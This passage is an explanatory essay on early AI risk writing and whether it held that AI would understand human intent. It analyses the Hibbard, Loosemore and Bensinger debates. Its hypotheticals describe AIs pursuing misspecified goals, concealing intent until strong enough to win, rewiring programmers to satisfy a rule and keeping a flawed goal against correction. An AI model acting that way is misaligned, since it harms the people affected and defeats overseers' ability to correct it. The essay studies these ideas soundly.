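# What AI risk writing before 2020 claimed about whether AI would understand human intent

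## Four different claims about whether an AI would understand us

Between 2000 and 2020, a fairly small group of writers argued that a very capable artificial intelligence could do enormous harm while pursuing exactly the goal its programmers gave it. They often told stories in which someone asks a machine for something harmless and the machine brings it about in a way nobody wanted, killing people. By 2023, GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from great quantities of text), could usually do what a person meant by a loosely worded request in English. Some readers went back to the stories and concluded that the writers had wrongly expected machines to be bad at understanding people. Several of the writers replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand people and had doubted only that it would care.

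Both sides quote the same texts, and much of their disagreement is about what "understand" means. The claim that an AI would understand us can mean four different things, and an author may accept one while denying another.

### The authors and the machine they had in mind

Much of the writing comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it took the name MIRI in January 2013. Yudkowsky wrote most of the early texts; Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger also worked there. The best-known author outside MIRI is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book brought these ideas to a wide audience.

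In the design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and that benefit people without harming them. The phrase came to cover both the machine and the project of designing one. According to the entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, researchers replaced the phrase with "AI alignment" from about 2015.

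These writers worried about superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, from the late 1990s, Bostrom defined the word as an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in nearly every field, including science, general wisdom and "social skills". An AI that outdoes people at social skills can presumably tell what they mean when they ask for something.

Writers in this group expected programmers to write a seed AI, a weaker first program that would improve itself into a superintelligence, rather than write the superintelligence directly. Bostrom's contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) describes a program that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same faster, and in one type of scenario the whole process takes weeks or hours. Yudkowsky had called a single seed AI on this path his "default" scenario in 2001, and he thought very fast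 improvement was both the likeliest outcome and the prudent one to plan for. This speed is why so much of the writing focuses on the first program. Muehlhauser and Helm (2011), in *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, set out the proposal that programmers make the AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control.

When AI risk writers before 2020 said that a program "wants" something, they usually meant that it has a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and tries to make the score as high as possible. In the standard form, the machine estimates the probability P(*s* | *a*) of each outcome *s* given each action *a*, and scores each outcome with U(*s*). It then takes the action for which the sum of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*) over all outcomes is largest. P contains everything the machine knows about people, including what they meant by an instruction, while U defines what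 it works towards. A more intelligent machine has a more accurate P, but nothing in this calculation improves its U.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the 2012 version of Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, states this assumption openly. It sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day, programs whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because such an agent might seize control of its own reward. It instead considers a future design with a utility function over states of affairs. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), however, a participant says that the easiest and fastest route to general AI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very unlike what someone would build with safety in mind from the start. The hand-designed seed AI was therefore partly a description of what people ought to build, and not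 every mention of it should be read as a forecast.

### The four claims

*Eventual understanding* is the claim that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people mean and want. It follows almost directly from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Yudkowsky accepted it in 2001. In his glossary, he imagined a superintelligence scanning a programmer's brain to find out what the programmer really wanted, then remarked that the scan should be unnecessary, since any strongly transhuman AI "should be quite capable of understanding a human mind".

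*Early understanding* is the claim that AI would understand ordinary human intent while still too weak to be dangerous. Someone can be certain that AI will eventually understand us and still doubt this claim. One reason for doubt is the expected speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that if AI improved quickly, AIs of roughly human ability "would exist very briefly, if at all". If a program needs near-human ability to understand what people mean, its programmers would then have almost no time to use that understanding. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) told Yudkowsky that the whole dispute is about this claim. The commenter wrote that everyone agrees Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand whatever humans understand, and that the disagreement is about what comes before superintelligence.

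*Specification*, which MIRI texts also call value identification, means putting what people want into a form that a machine can use as its goal. The claim is that programmers would find this hard, regardless of what the machine knows. As Barnett points out, an AI could lie about what it knows or stay silent, so its knowledge might be of no use to them. A programmer who has solved specification has a function that gives the value of any outcome on request.

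*Motivation* is the question of whether an AI acts on what people want, as distinct from knowing what they want. MIRI's version of the claim is that knowing what people want will not make an AI care about it, and that getting an AI to care is a separate, hard problem.

These distinctions predate the current debate, though Yudkowsky drew them slightly differently in 2001. He separated the problems of building an AI that makes a given decision correctly ("content"), one that can learn Friendliness ("acquisition"), and one that wants to learn it ("structure"). Acquisition is roughly understanding, and structure is roughly motivation. Content overlaps with specification but is narrower, since a programmer could get a hundred decisions right without having a general rule. Yudkowsky thought acquisition was probably the hardest of the three in absolute terms. But he also thought researchers would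 have to solve it in general before they could build an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness, so he identified structure as the problem unique to his field.

### One accident, four causes

Suppose a hospital puts a machine in charge of medication on a ward of twenty patients and tells it to keep them comfortable. By morning it has sedated all twenty. Any one of the four things could have gone wrong while the other three were fine or irrelevant.

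Eventual understanding would fail if a machine as capable as machines ever get still believed that the nurses meant sedation. It would have the right aim, to do what the nurses meant, but no further improvement would correct its false belief about what they meant.

The machine may instead be crude. It has learnt from ward records that comfortable patients lie still and do not ring the bell, but not that people like to be awake when their children visit. A later version would know this, so the machine lacks early understanding but could still gain it eventually. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can still correct the machine. If it has already rebuilt itself to keep patients still and stop them ringing, the later version will know what the nurses meant and carry on sedating. The authors feared this sequence in a seed AI.

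In another version of the example, the programmers do not trust the word "comfortable" and write a rule instead. Each patient reports pain every hour on a scale from 0 to 10, and the machine must keep the total as low as it can. Good nursing gets the average down to 2, for a total of 40. But the program counts no report as zero, and unconscious patients report nothing, so the machine sedates everyone and gets the total down to 0. It may predict in detail how appalled the nurses will be, but the programmers specified the goal badly, and nothing in the rule refers to the nurses' reaction.

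In the last case, the programmers write down the right goal, but the machine ends up with the wrong motivation. They have a program that takes a description of any ward and rates it as a good nurse would, and it rates mass sedation as dreadful. They use this program to score the machine's work during training. On the training wards, high scores happened to go with quiet, so the machine came to pursue quiet. It can consult the program, predict the dreadful rating, and sedate everyone anyway.

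We can tell most of these cases apart by finding out what the machine predicts the nurses would think of the sedated ward, and by correctly applying the programmers' goal to that ward.

| What failed | Does the machine predict that the nurses would approve? | How does the sedated ward score on the programmers' goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual understanding | Yes, however capable it becomes | Badly |
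| Early understanding | Yes at first, no later | Badly |
| Specification | No | Very well |
| Motivation | No | Badly |

The four claims are not entirely independent. A machine that understands people while it is weak will presumably still understand them when it is strong, though later understanding doesn't imply early understanding. Greater intelligence corrects only the crude machine's false belief and does not fix a bad rule or a wrong motive.

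If a storyteller says only that the ward was silent in the morning, we can't tell which of these happened. Most of the famous stories in this literature stop at about that point, so readers can draw opposite lessons from them.

### What to ask of a passage

A sentence about whether an AI would understand us may concern the machine's beliefs, the machine's goal, or the programmers' ability to write the goal down. The word "misinterpret" is about beliefs. When Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in 2011 that it is "difficult to specify" what they wanted an AI to want, they were describing a difficulty for people. Yudkowsky's glossary remark about transhuman AI understanding a human mind is about the machine's beliefs. The two statements are compatible, though they can look like a contradiction within one institute.

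The claims also concern different stages of an AI's development, and a quotation about one stage is poor evidence of what its author believed about another. Old texts use "AI" for both the seed and the superintelligence, sometimes within a paragraph, and Yudkowsky's 2001 definition of Friendly AI deliberately covers systems from the point of making real-world plans onward. The glossary remark concerns a mature system, while Muehlhauser and Helm's concerns a program that is still weak, just before self-improvement.

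Some passages don't clearly answer either question. In the same 2001 document, Yudkowsky discusses an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware when someone asks it to solve a famous mathematical problem. He says his readers recognise this as unfriendly because they have complicated mental machinery for judging such things. He adds that if someone can build an AI that "fully understands that complexity", design compromises may be unnecessary. He could mean an AI that can predict our judgements, or one that judges as we do. The "if" might express real doubt or ordinary caution.

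Whether the wording is original is less clear than the quotations in circulation suggest. *Creating Friendly AI* is dated 15 June 2001 and followed several drafts, but the copy MIRI distributes bears a name the institute adopted only in 2013, so that copy was prepared more than eleven years after the date on it. Anyone quoting the paper should therefore specify which copy they used, although the later copy is not evidence that the argument was altered. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that the information was current as of May 2004 and that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June. A parenthesis in the same paragraph adds that it took two days.

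The most consequential case is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 story about a wish that goes wrong. In May 2024 he added a signed note above the original text. In it, he denies that the piece ever argued that superintelligences would find it hard to understand or predict human values, and says its point is how complex those values are. The note is good evidence of how Yudkowsky read his own work in 2024, but evidence of what he was claiming in 2007 has to come from the original text and his other writing from those years.

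Readers have interpreted early AI risk writing in three ways. Some hold that its stories work only if the AI misunderstands what people ask of it, so machines that plainly do understand have refuted them. Bensinger argued in 2013 that the authors assumed an AI that understands people very well but does not care what they meant. Barnett argued in 2023 that the authors granted that a superintelligence would understand us, and separately claimed that it would be hard to state our values in a form a machine could use.

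## The objection that a dangerous AI could not misread its instructions

An AI that could defeat humanity would have to be very good at predicting people, including what they notice, whom they trust and when they will reach for the off switch. If an AI heard someone ask to be made happy and concluded that they wanted their face fixed in a permanent grin, it would presumably understand people too poorly to defeat them.

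Long before GPT-4, critics argued against Yudkowsky and his colleagues that a dangerous AI could not misread its instructions. This is a good argument that an AI would eventually understand what people mean, which Yudkowsky had accepted in 2001. To show that the AI would be safe, though, the critics must also show that it would act on that understanding. Whether the early stories allowed for an AI that understands people and harms them anyway depends on exactly how each story describes the accident. The best one to check is about a galaxy covered in smiley faces, because its author and the person it criticized argued over it in writing.

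### Training a machine on happy faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the article *Super-intelligent Machines*. He thought programmers should control intelligent machines by giving them emotions, above all love for people, rather than laws. Yudkowsky (2006) quoted the central passage in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. In that passage, Hibbard proposed that programmers first build "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines, which would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not. The complex machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and use the predictions as values.

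Yudkowsky attacked this idea on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal, and so would a drug. He added that the AI would seem to work for as long as it lacked the physical power to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard (2003) answered the next day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice is a simple value of his, yet it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

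The example works only because Hibbard cares about his wife. If he cared only about the sound, a tape recorder would satisfy him, and his excellent model of the world would help him choose a good one. In Yudkowsky's 2003 version, the AI holds back until it can win, so it must already know that people would disapprove and try to stop it.

### The smiley faces of 2006

Yudkowsky changed the example from mannequins to smiley faces in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he circulated in draft in June 2006. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. He used Hibbard's proposal to illustrate "technical failure", in which a program "faithfully executes as you programmed it" but does not do what the programmer thinks it does. He asked whether a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) trained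 to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If it would, and if an AI hard-wired to the network had the power, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" That question has the same wording in the draft and in the published chapter, where he goes on to suggest that the answer is yes.

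Hibbard (2006) objected at once in the same email thread, replying that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build systems that recognize human expressions more accurately than a person does. He told Yudkowsky not to assume an implementation so poor that it failed at distinctions "trivial to current humans". In *Reply to AIRisk*, on his website, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but also "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

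In a further email, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to specify whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from reward and penalty, must lead to a failure of intelligence or to a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered on 12 June 2006 that he was discussing a failure of friendliness. He had given the reason six days earlier: "The AI *is* the code." Nobody gives the AI a program to check and reject if it looks wrong. If the trained network supplies the reward, the AI works towards whatever the network counts as a smile.

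Suppose the network gives one point for everything it classifies as a smiling face. The AI could make ten billion people smile, or it could use the same matter to make a trillion trillion tiny faces and score far more points. It may correctly predict that nobody would call the tiny faces happy, but that prediction does not change the score, so it makes the tiny faces.

The contradiction Hibbard saw disappears on this account, because the AI as a whole is intelligent enough to control the galaxy while the network that supplies its reward is crude. Hibbard's 2001 wording fits this account. In his proposal, simple machines do the learning and programmers then fix the result in place, so the AI's later intelligence cannot improve the recogniser. He could still say that good engineers would fix a good recogniser in place. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineers and does not make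 Yudkowsky's story inconsistent.

### What Yudkowsky left readers to work out

The passage in the chapter is much less explicit than this. Yudkowsky describes an AI "hard-wired" to the network's code, and a careful reader can infer that the network is the goal. He does not add that the rest of the AI would know better. He asks how the network would classify a picture, which sounds like a question about perception, and he puts it beside a story about a network that did learn the wrong thing.

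In his August 2008 post *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky tells a story about the US Army trying to detect camouflaged tanks. He warns that he has never found an original source and that the story may not be true. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each set, and it classifies the remaining 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

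Hibbard called this a failure of intelligence, which is understandable because the network has no separate representation of what a tank is. The story therefore cannot illustrate an AI that knows the difference and ignores it, but it does illustrate how a programmer could give an AI the wrong goal without noticing. Yudkowsky argued in his emails that even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. He also pointed out that the result looks stupid only because we know what the Army wanted. Someone who wanted a weather detector and got a tank detector from the same photographs would be just as dissatisfied.

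*Magical Categories* quantifies the problem using black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept here is a rule that labels every image yes or no, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each new labelled image rules out half of those remaining. After 100 images, 2^(N − 100) concepts still fit every label, and half of them would label any given unseen image yes. The labels alone therefore cannot determine how to classify a new image. A network generalises only because its design favours some concepts over others. Researchers call this preference inductive bias, and it may not match what the network's users had in mind.

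Yudkowsky separated the ability to tell two things apart from the ability to classify them as someone intends. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but he denied that it would therefore classify them as Hibbard wished, counting only the human one as a smile.

His concession here was narrow. In his sense, a program can discriminate between two images if it can check that they are not identical, even if it does not know which of them a person would call a smile. In his email of 6 June he had mocked the suggestion that a superintelligence (SI) would know: "Oh, so the SI will know 'That's not what we really mean.'" Someone who reads only the chapter and these replies could reasonably conclude that he expected the AI to be wrong about what people mean.

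### "It's not that stupid"

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had written a formal measure of machine intelligence with Marcus Hutter, challenged him on this in the comments under the post. Legg agreed that rewarding an AI for happy faces was a bad idea. But he thought that intelligence requires reliable abstractions, and that a superintelligence would have very good ones. He argued that it might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but would not do so by mistaking smiling faces for happy people, because it was "not that stupid".

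Yudkowsky gave two replies. The first questioned whether there is a single correct abstraction for an AI to find. An apple, he said, is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and which of these matters depends on what you want it for. The second supposed that a superintelligence would not confuse smiling faces with happiness. He wrote that this would count against Hibbard, because an AI that knew the difference would "go on focusing on smiling faces, not happiness". Yudkowsky later said he had always had this separation between understanding and motivation in mind. He did express it in 2008, but in a comment that few readers of the chapter would have seen.

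The post contains a similar argument. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard succeeds completely, so that the AI's concept of a smile covers exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it is powerful, it will "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and make copies. The recogniser works correctly in this version, so Hibbard's complaint about stupid machines does not apply. A commenter who found the smiley faces extremely implausible suggested that Yudkowsky could have made his point with an AI that puts a drug in the water supply and leaves everyone deeply content. That example would have been better for the chapter, because critics could not object that the AI had misclassified a picture.

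Other passages in *Magical Categories* suggest that an uncaring AI was not Yudkowsky's only worry. He wrote that the real problem is "one of communication", not, as a novice thinks, one of forcing an AI to do what you want. By this he meant the problem of conveying the boundaries of a category such as "good" when no set of examples can mark them all. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. He said that an AI shown pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece cannot learn from them whether switching off her life support is murder, since nobody in ancient Greece faced that question. This is mainly a claim about specification, but it is also a reason to think that an AI with limited training would not know what we want, let alone adopt it.

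Legg answered that too, arguing that a machine with wide experience, rather than a few biased photographs, would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, including things people cannot define. He suspected that it "won't then be all that hard" to make these models its goals, because programmers could open up its "brain" and find them. The machine's understanding would then replace much of what programmers would otherwise have to specify. The proposal relies on programmers being able to open the machine up safely once the models are good enough, and Legg did not say when that would be.

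### Rewarding agreement

By 2006 Hibbard no longer defended the part of his proposal that Yudkowsky had quoted. He now proposed two learning processes. One would learn to recognise human happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to act, with people's happiness as its reward. In the fullest statement of his case, Hibbard argued that people know what others mean because they agree about most classifications. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans".

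That "if" brought Hibbard closer to Yudkowsky's position than either man acknowledged. Intelligence leads an AI to the right classification only if the AI already has agreement with people as its goal. The two still disagreed about whether programmers could reward agreement without getting a fake version of it. Yudkowsky had said that they could not, because the AI could build tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard would presumably reply that people do not count a speaker as a person agreeing. But the AI needs a rule for what counts as agreement before people's agreement can correct it, and in Hibbard's design the first version of that rule comes from whatever the AI has learned so far.

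Hibbard also asked for a fairer test, in which the AI would keep relearning how to recognise people, count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people, average happiness so that it gains nothing by multiplying people, and model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and said it had no bearing on his criticism. That was a weak response, because if the problem is as general as he claimed, it should have been possible to show it in the better design, and he declined to try.

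Hibbard thought superintelligence could be harmful. The *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (April 2012) starts from points he and Muehlhauser agreed on, including that AI with human-level general ability poses existential risks and that making it go well takes careful effort.

### Loosemore and the machine that cannot doubt itself

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, extended Hibbard's complaint about one story to all stories of its kind. He accepted that powerful AI was possible, and had co-written a 2012 chapter called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". The title of Loosemore (2014), *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, comes from Gary Marcus's remark in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore called the smiley-face AI the "Smiley Tiling Berserker" and thought Hibbard's reply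 to it "quite reasonable".

Loosemore asks us to imagine the programmers confronting the nanny AI. They tell it that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan which violently conflicts with their intentions is a perfect example. The story continues only if the nanny answers "I don't care". Loosemore thinks a machine could answer this way only if its designers had built in what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the machine cannot consider that its own reasoning may have led it to an absurd conclusion.

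Loosemore argues that no superintelligence could accept a doctrine that treats its conclusions as final, because it would know how its own reasoning can fail. It would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that new information can overturn old knowledge and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that its builders may still be revising its methods of reasoning, and that it has to cut searches short, sometimes at a point that affects the answer. The doctrine contradicts this knowledge, and Loosemore expects the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

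The nanny's answer, "I don't care", doesn't fit this argument, because a nanny that believed it was infallible would say "You are wrong" or "That is what you meant". If the nanny doesn't care, it can accept everything the programmers tell it, including that they made a mistake when they wrote its goal. It can also doubt its own reasoning and check several times that the drip really does produce the most pleasure. But these doubts are about how to reach the goal, and they lead back to the programmers' intentions only if the goal refers to those intentions. The same applies to the redesign, since the machine would judge any new design by the goal it already has.

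Loosemore's point about design is more persuasive. He thought that Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and others had assumed a kind of machine he called Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as statements about the world, built from parts that each have a clear meaning, and a separate system holds the goals and calculates which outcome scores highest. In the alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Motivation works the same way, so no single statement of the goal can ruin everything. A dopamine drip might satisfy "people should feel pleasure", but it would conflict with hundreds of other things the system had learned about how people live, and together these would outweigh it. Loosemore said that no machine of the logical kind had come close to human ability, while the roughly seven billion people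 alive were working examples of the other kind.

This is a fair criticism of the authors' confidence. They usually reasoned about a machine with an explicit utility function, and Loosemore's alternative is more like neural networks, the technology behind language models. But the seven billion people he uses as examples include many who understood exactly what others wanted and still hurt them. A constraint system is safe only if the constraints it has learned include respect for what people want and give that respect enough weight.

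### "Do What I Mean"

If the danger is a mistake in the goal, programmers could add code that makes the AI check with them before it acts. Yudkowsky discussed this in a 2011 paper, "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI", which Loosemore quotes at length. He wrote that people who share Hibbard's reaction imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that receives its code as a set of instructions and can reinterpret them if the programmer has made a mistake. He agreed that having an AI check its code against the programmers' wishes would be "an extremely good idea". But if the check works by making the AI prefer satisfied programmers, he argued, the AI might satisfy them most by rewiring their brains. Programmers can try to write code that amounts to Do What I Mean, he wrote, but "it is possible to mess up that code as well".

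Loosemore found it absurd that an AI required to ask its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before asking. He took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would break the checking rule because doing so was more efficient. His criticism became sharper as he revised the paper. In the version published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in July 2014, he called the move "sleight-of-hand". In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, posted on LessWrong in 2015, he called it "a bait-and-switch" and said that Yudkowsky had designed his machine to fail by putting efficiency above everything else.

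In the Yudkowsky passage that Loosemore quotes, however, the AI follows its rule. The rule is to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, which Yudkowsky writes "might be more maximally fulfilled" by rewiring the programmers than by changing the code. If an honest correction leaves them 90 per cent satisfied and rewiring leaves them 100 per cent satisfied, the AI follows the rule by rewiring them. Giving efficiency a lower priority would not change this.

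Loosemore has a good point about a different rule, that an AI must get permission before it does anything at all. An AI that follows this rule cannot begin with the rewiring. Yudkowsky's only reply is that programmers can get that code wrong too. They would have to decide what counts as permission, and whether the AI needs permission for the conversation in which it talks them into something. Specifying these things may be easier than describing everything people value, but the quoted passage does not address that possibility.

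Loosemore's reading of the stories is clearest in his 2015 revision, where he added that these machines are "supposed to interpret their goals in an extremely literal fashion", which leads them to peculiar readings of words. This is wrong about the smiley-face story, because the AI there interprets no words and gets its goal from a network trained on pictures.

But Loosemore was also answering a passage from MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, by Muehlhauser, and his objection to it is much stronger. Muehlhauser wrote that even a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity" could go badly wrong, and he gave the example of a superintelligence that rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. A truly benevolent machine would do this only if it were mistaken about what is good for people, and Loosemore was entitled to ask how a superintelligence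 could make that mistake. Muehlhauser's next sentence describes a machine programmed "to maximize human happiness", which is a different and worse goal, and a machine with that goal need not be mistaken about anything. He probably meant this second machine, so a defender of these stories has to give up his word "benevolence" before replying, as Bensinger did in 2013, that the AI would know what people meant and not act on it.

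## The 2013 reply: the AI would know what we meant and not act on it

Rob Bensinger posted "The genie knows, but doesn't care" on LessWrong on 6 September 2013. He was replying to an article Loosemore had published through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in November 2012, before the "Maverick Nanny" paper. Bensinger quotes its main argument, that a machine too confused to distinguish maximising pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would never have become powerful.

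Bensinger accepts that a superintelligence would know what we meant, but denies that this makes anyone safe. He works in communications at MIRI, and his LessWrong profile says that his posts give his own views and not necessarily MIRI's, though the two agree about a lot. His essay is good evidence of how a defender of the early stories understood them in 2013, but weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky had meant by them years before.

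### The missing explanation

The essay opens with a joke in which Bensinger summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and finds himself in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the AI can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to do what he asked, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It can't hate him, because someone would have had to build it to hate him. He has no explanations left, so he concludes that the disaster never happened.

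If this reasoning worked, programmers would only have to tell an AI to be friendly. If the AI didn't understand the instruction, it would be too stupid to hurt anyone, and if it did understand, they could easily design it to obey.

The missing explanation is that the AI understood the wish but did not care what the wisher meant by it. Bensinger thinks people overlook this because genies in fiction are either malicious or incompetent. A real wish-granting machine, if it responded to spoken commands at all, would respond in whatever way best fitted its own values.

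This shows that the opening argument is invalid, but not that the fourth explanation is likely. Programmers would try to build an AI that cared about what they meant, and most of the essay is about why they might fail.

### Three routes to the right goal

Bensinger compares three approaches programmers could try, which he labels A, B and C. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to avoid another sedated ward. In approach A, its programmers would solve the general problem of what sentences mean, build a machine that follows the real meaning of its instructions, and then tell it to satisfy the patients' preferences. In approach B, they would solve the general problem of what a preference is and program the machine directly to find out what the patients prefer and provide it. In approach C, they would work out the patients' preferences themselves and write them into the machine.

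The proposal to just tell the AI what we want is route A. Bensinger calls it "indirect indirect normativity", because the machine has to interpret a sentence before it can look for anyone's preferences. He makes seven objections to treating it as a solution.

His first objection is that someone has to write the code that makes the seed AI understand people. They can't tell it to understand what they mean, because it may not yet be sophisticated enough to understand that instruction.

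He then doubts that meaning is a single problem. Brains may encode different kinds of content in very different ways, which would leave programmers with thousands of problems and no general algorithm. Third, he objects that solving meaning might require solving preference, because a machine that can apply any human concept must be able to apply the concepts people use for what they value. Programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" would then be at least as hard as programming it to be friendly.

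The fourth and fifth objections suppose that meaning and preference are separate problems. Meaning could still be the harder one, since language evolved recently and may be messier than our values or vary more from person to person. Even if meaning is easier, it may be extremely difficult, because no simple list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures what a sentence means.

Bensinger words most of this cautiously, with "may" and "not inconceivable". His objections are good reasons not to rely on route A, but they don't show that it is harder than route B. He also assumes that programmers need a theory of meaning before they can build a machine that follows what people mean. Children learn to understand their parents even though nobody in the family has a theory of meaning, and Bensinger doesn't discuss a machine that learns in a similar way.

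The sixth objection is about what happens after the seed understands its instructions. Someone who makes a request relies on the listener to consider goals that the request leaves out. Bensinger writes that an AI that does not already understand and care about human values might "misunderstand (or misvalue)" those unstated goals. He doesn't say whether he thinks a false belief or a wrong motive is more likely.

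His last objection was that nobody can ask a superintelligence for the code to build it before it exists. He thought this point confused people most, and he spent much of the essay on it.

### The seed is not the superintelligence

Bensinger introduces the point with another quotation from a critic. The critic says that a superintelligent AI must know that people want paperclips made without killing anyone, so programmers can fix the problem by telling it to make paperclips in the way they mean.

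Bensinger replies that the critic has confused the superintelligence with the seed, the earlier AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. The superintelligence knows what the programmers mean, but they have to write the utility function for the seed, when they do not fully understand human values or meaning themselves. The seed eventually understands both better than they do, but the function they wrote still determines what it does with this understanding.

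The argument depends on the assumption, which Bensinger mostly leaves implicit, that a self-improving AI judges each possible change to itself by its current goal. In the hospital example, good nursing lowers the total pain score to 40, and sedating everyone lowers it to 0. Suppose the AI has improved enough to understand exactly what the nurses wanted, and it considers rewriting its goal to match. It predicts that with the new goal it would nurse the patients well and get a total of 40, while with its current goal it would get 0. Because its current goal is to minimize the total, it keeps that goal. Understanding the nurses better only makes it more certain of the comparison.

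Programmers might try to get round this by putting an instruction in the seed to replace its values with friendly ones once it is intelligent enough to know what those are. Bensinger answers that they would have to write the instruction in code. The program has no built-in definition of what they mean by "friendly", so they must give it criteria for recognising friendliness. He writes that "we lose the world" if one of those criteria is slightly wrong.

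He allows one exception. If programmers found the code that makes an AI care about their true intentions, the AI would reliably change itself to fit those intentions better as it came to understand them. He adds that finding this code would mean solving the problem of Friendly AI. Later understanding can therefore refine an AI's goal only if that goal already refers to what people meant.

This part of the argument is convincing if the AI works as Bensinger assumes, with a goal that stays fixed while its knowledge improves. He offers much less support for the claim that a slightly wrong criterion would be fatal. He says value is fragile and complex, but a goal that refers to the programmers' intentions need not describe everything they value. He does not work out how accurate that reference would have to be, or whether programmers could correct it while the AI was still weak.

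Bensinger also gives three reasons to expect powerful AI before anyone solves Friendliness. Far more people work on AI than on Friendliness. Intelligence is useful for nearly every goal and friendliness for very few, so short-sighted developers will want intelligence more. Intelligence can also improve in small steps from a clumsy start, while a half-good AI that edits its own morality is at least as likely to end up 40 per cent good as 60 per cent good. He thinks it is easy to reward a machine for reasoning better but hard to reward it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

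In his summary he describes this as a race between "a decent artificial programmer" and "an excellent artificial ethicist". A decent programmer is enough to start self-improvement, but he thinks it would take more than a decent ethicist to make the result safe.

### Bensinger on the four claims

Bensinger fully accepts that a superintelligence would eventually understand what people want. He writes that the genie should understand the wish "better than you do", and that even an unfriendly superintelligence will be able to work out the whole theory of friendliness. It would be unfair to cite his essay as a prediction that a superintelligence would be confused about this.

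He doubts that an AI would understand human preferences early on. He says a seed AI that has not yet begun its rapid self-improvement "need not" be able both to rewrite software well and to work out what humanity prefers, and that being a good programmer does not make anyone a great moral philosopher. He does not rule out early understanding, but he refuses to count on it and gives few signs of expecting it. He concludes from his seven objections that the linguistic competence of a general AI "isn't easy or solved".

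The title is about motivation, but Bensinger sees specification as the main obstacle. He argues that programmers can't make an AI care about friendliness unless they can pick it out from all the other possible utility functions in enough detail to direct the AI to "it and it alone". Throughout his argument about the seed, the AI pursues the goal written in its code. He says almost nothing about the other way motivation can fail, in which programmers write down the right goal but training gives the AI a different one.

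Quoting only the title can make it sound as though Bensinger thought the hard part began after someone had managed to state what people want. In the essay, an AI doesn't care because nobody has managed to do so.

### What the genie does not care about

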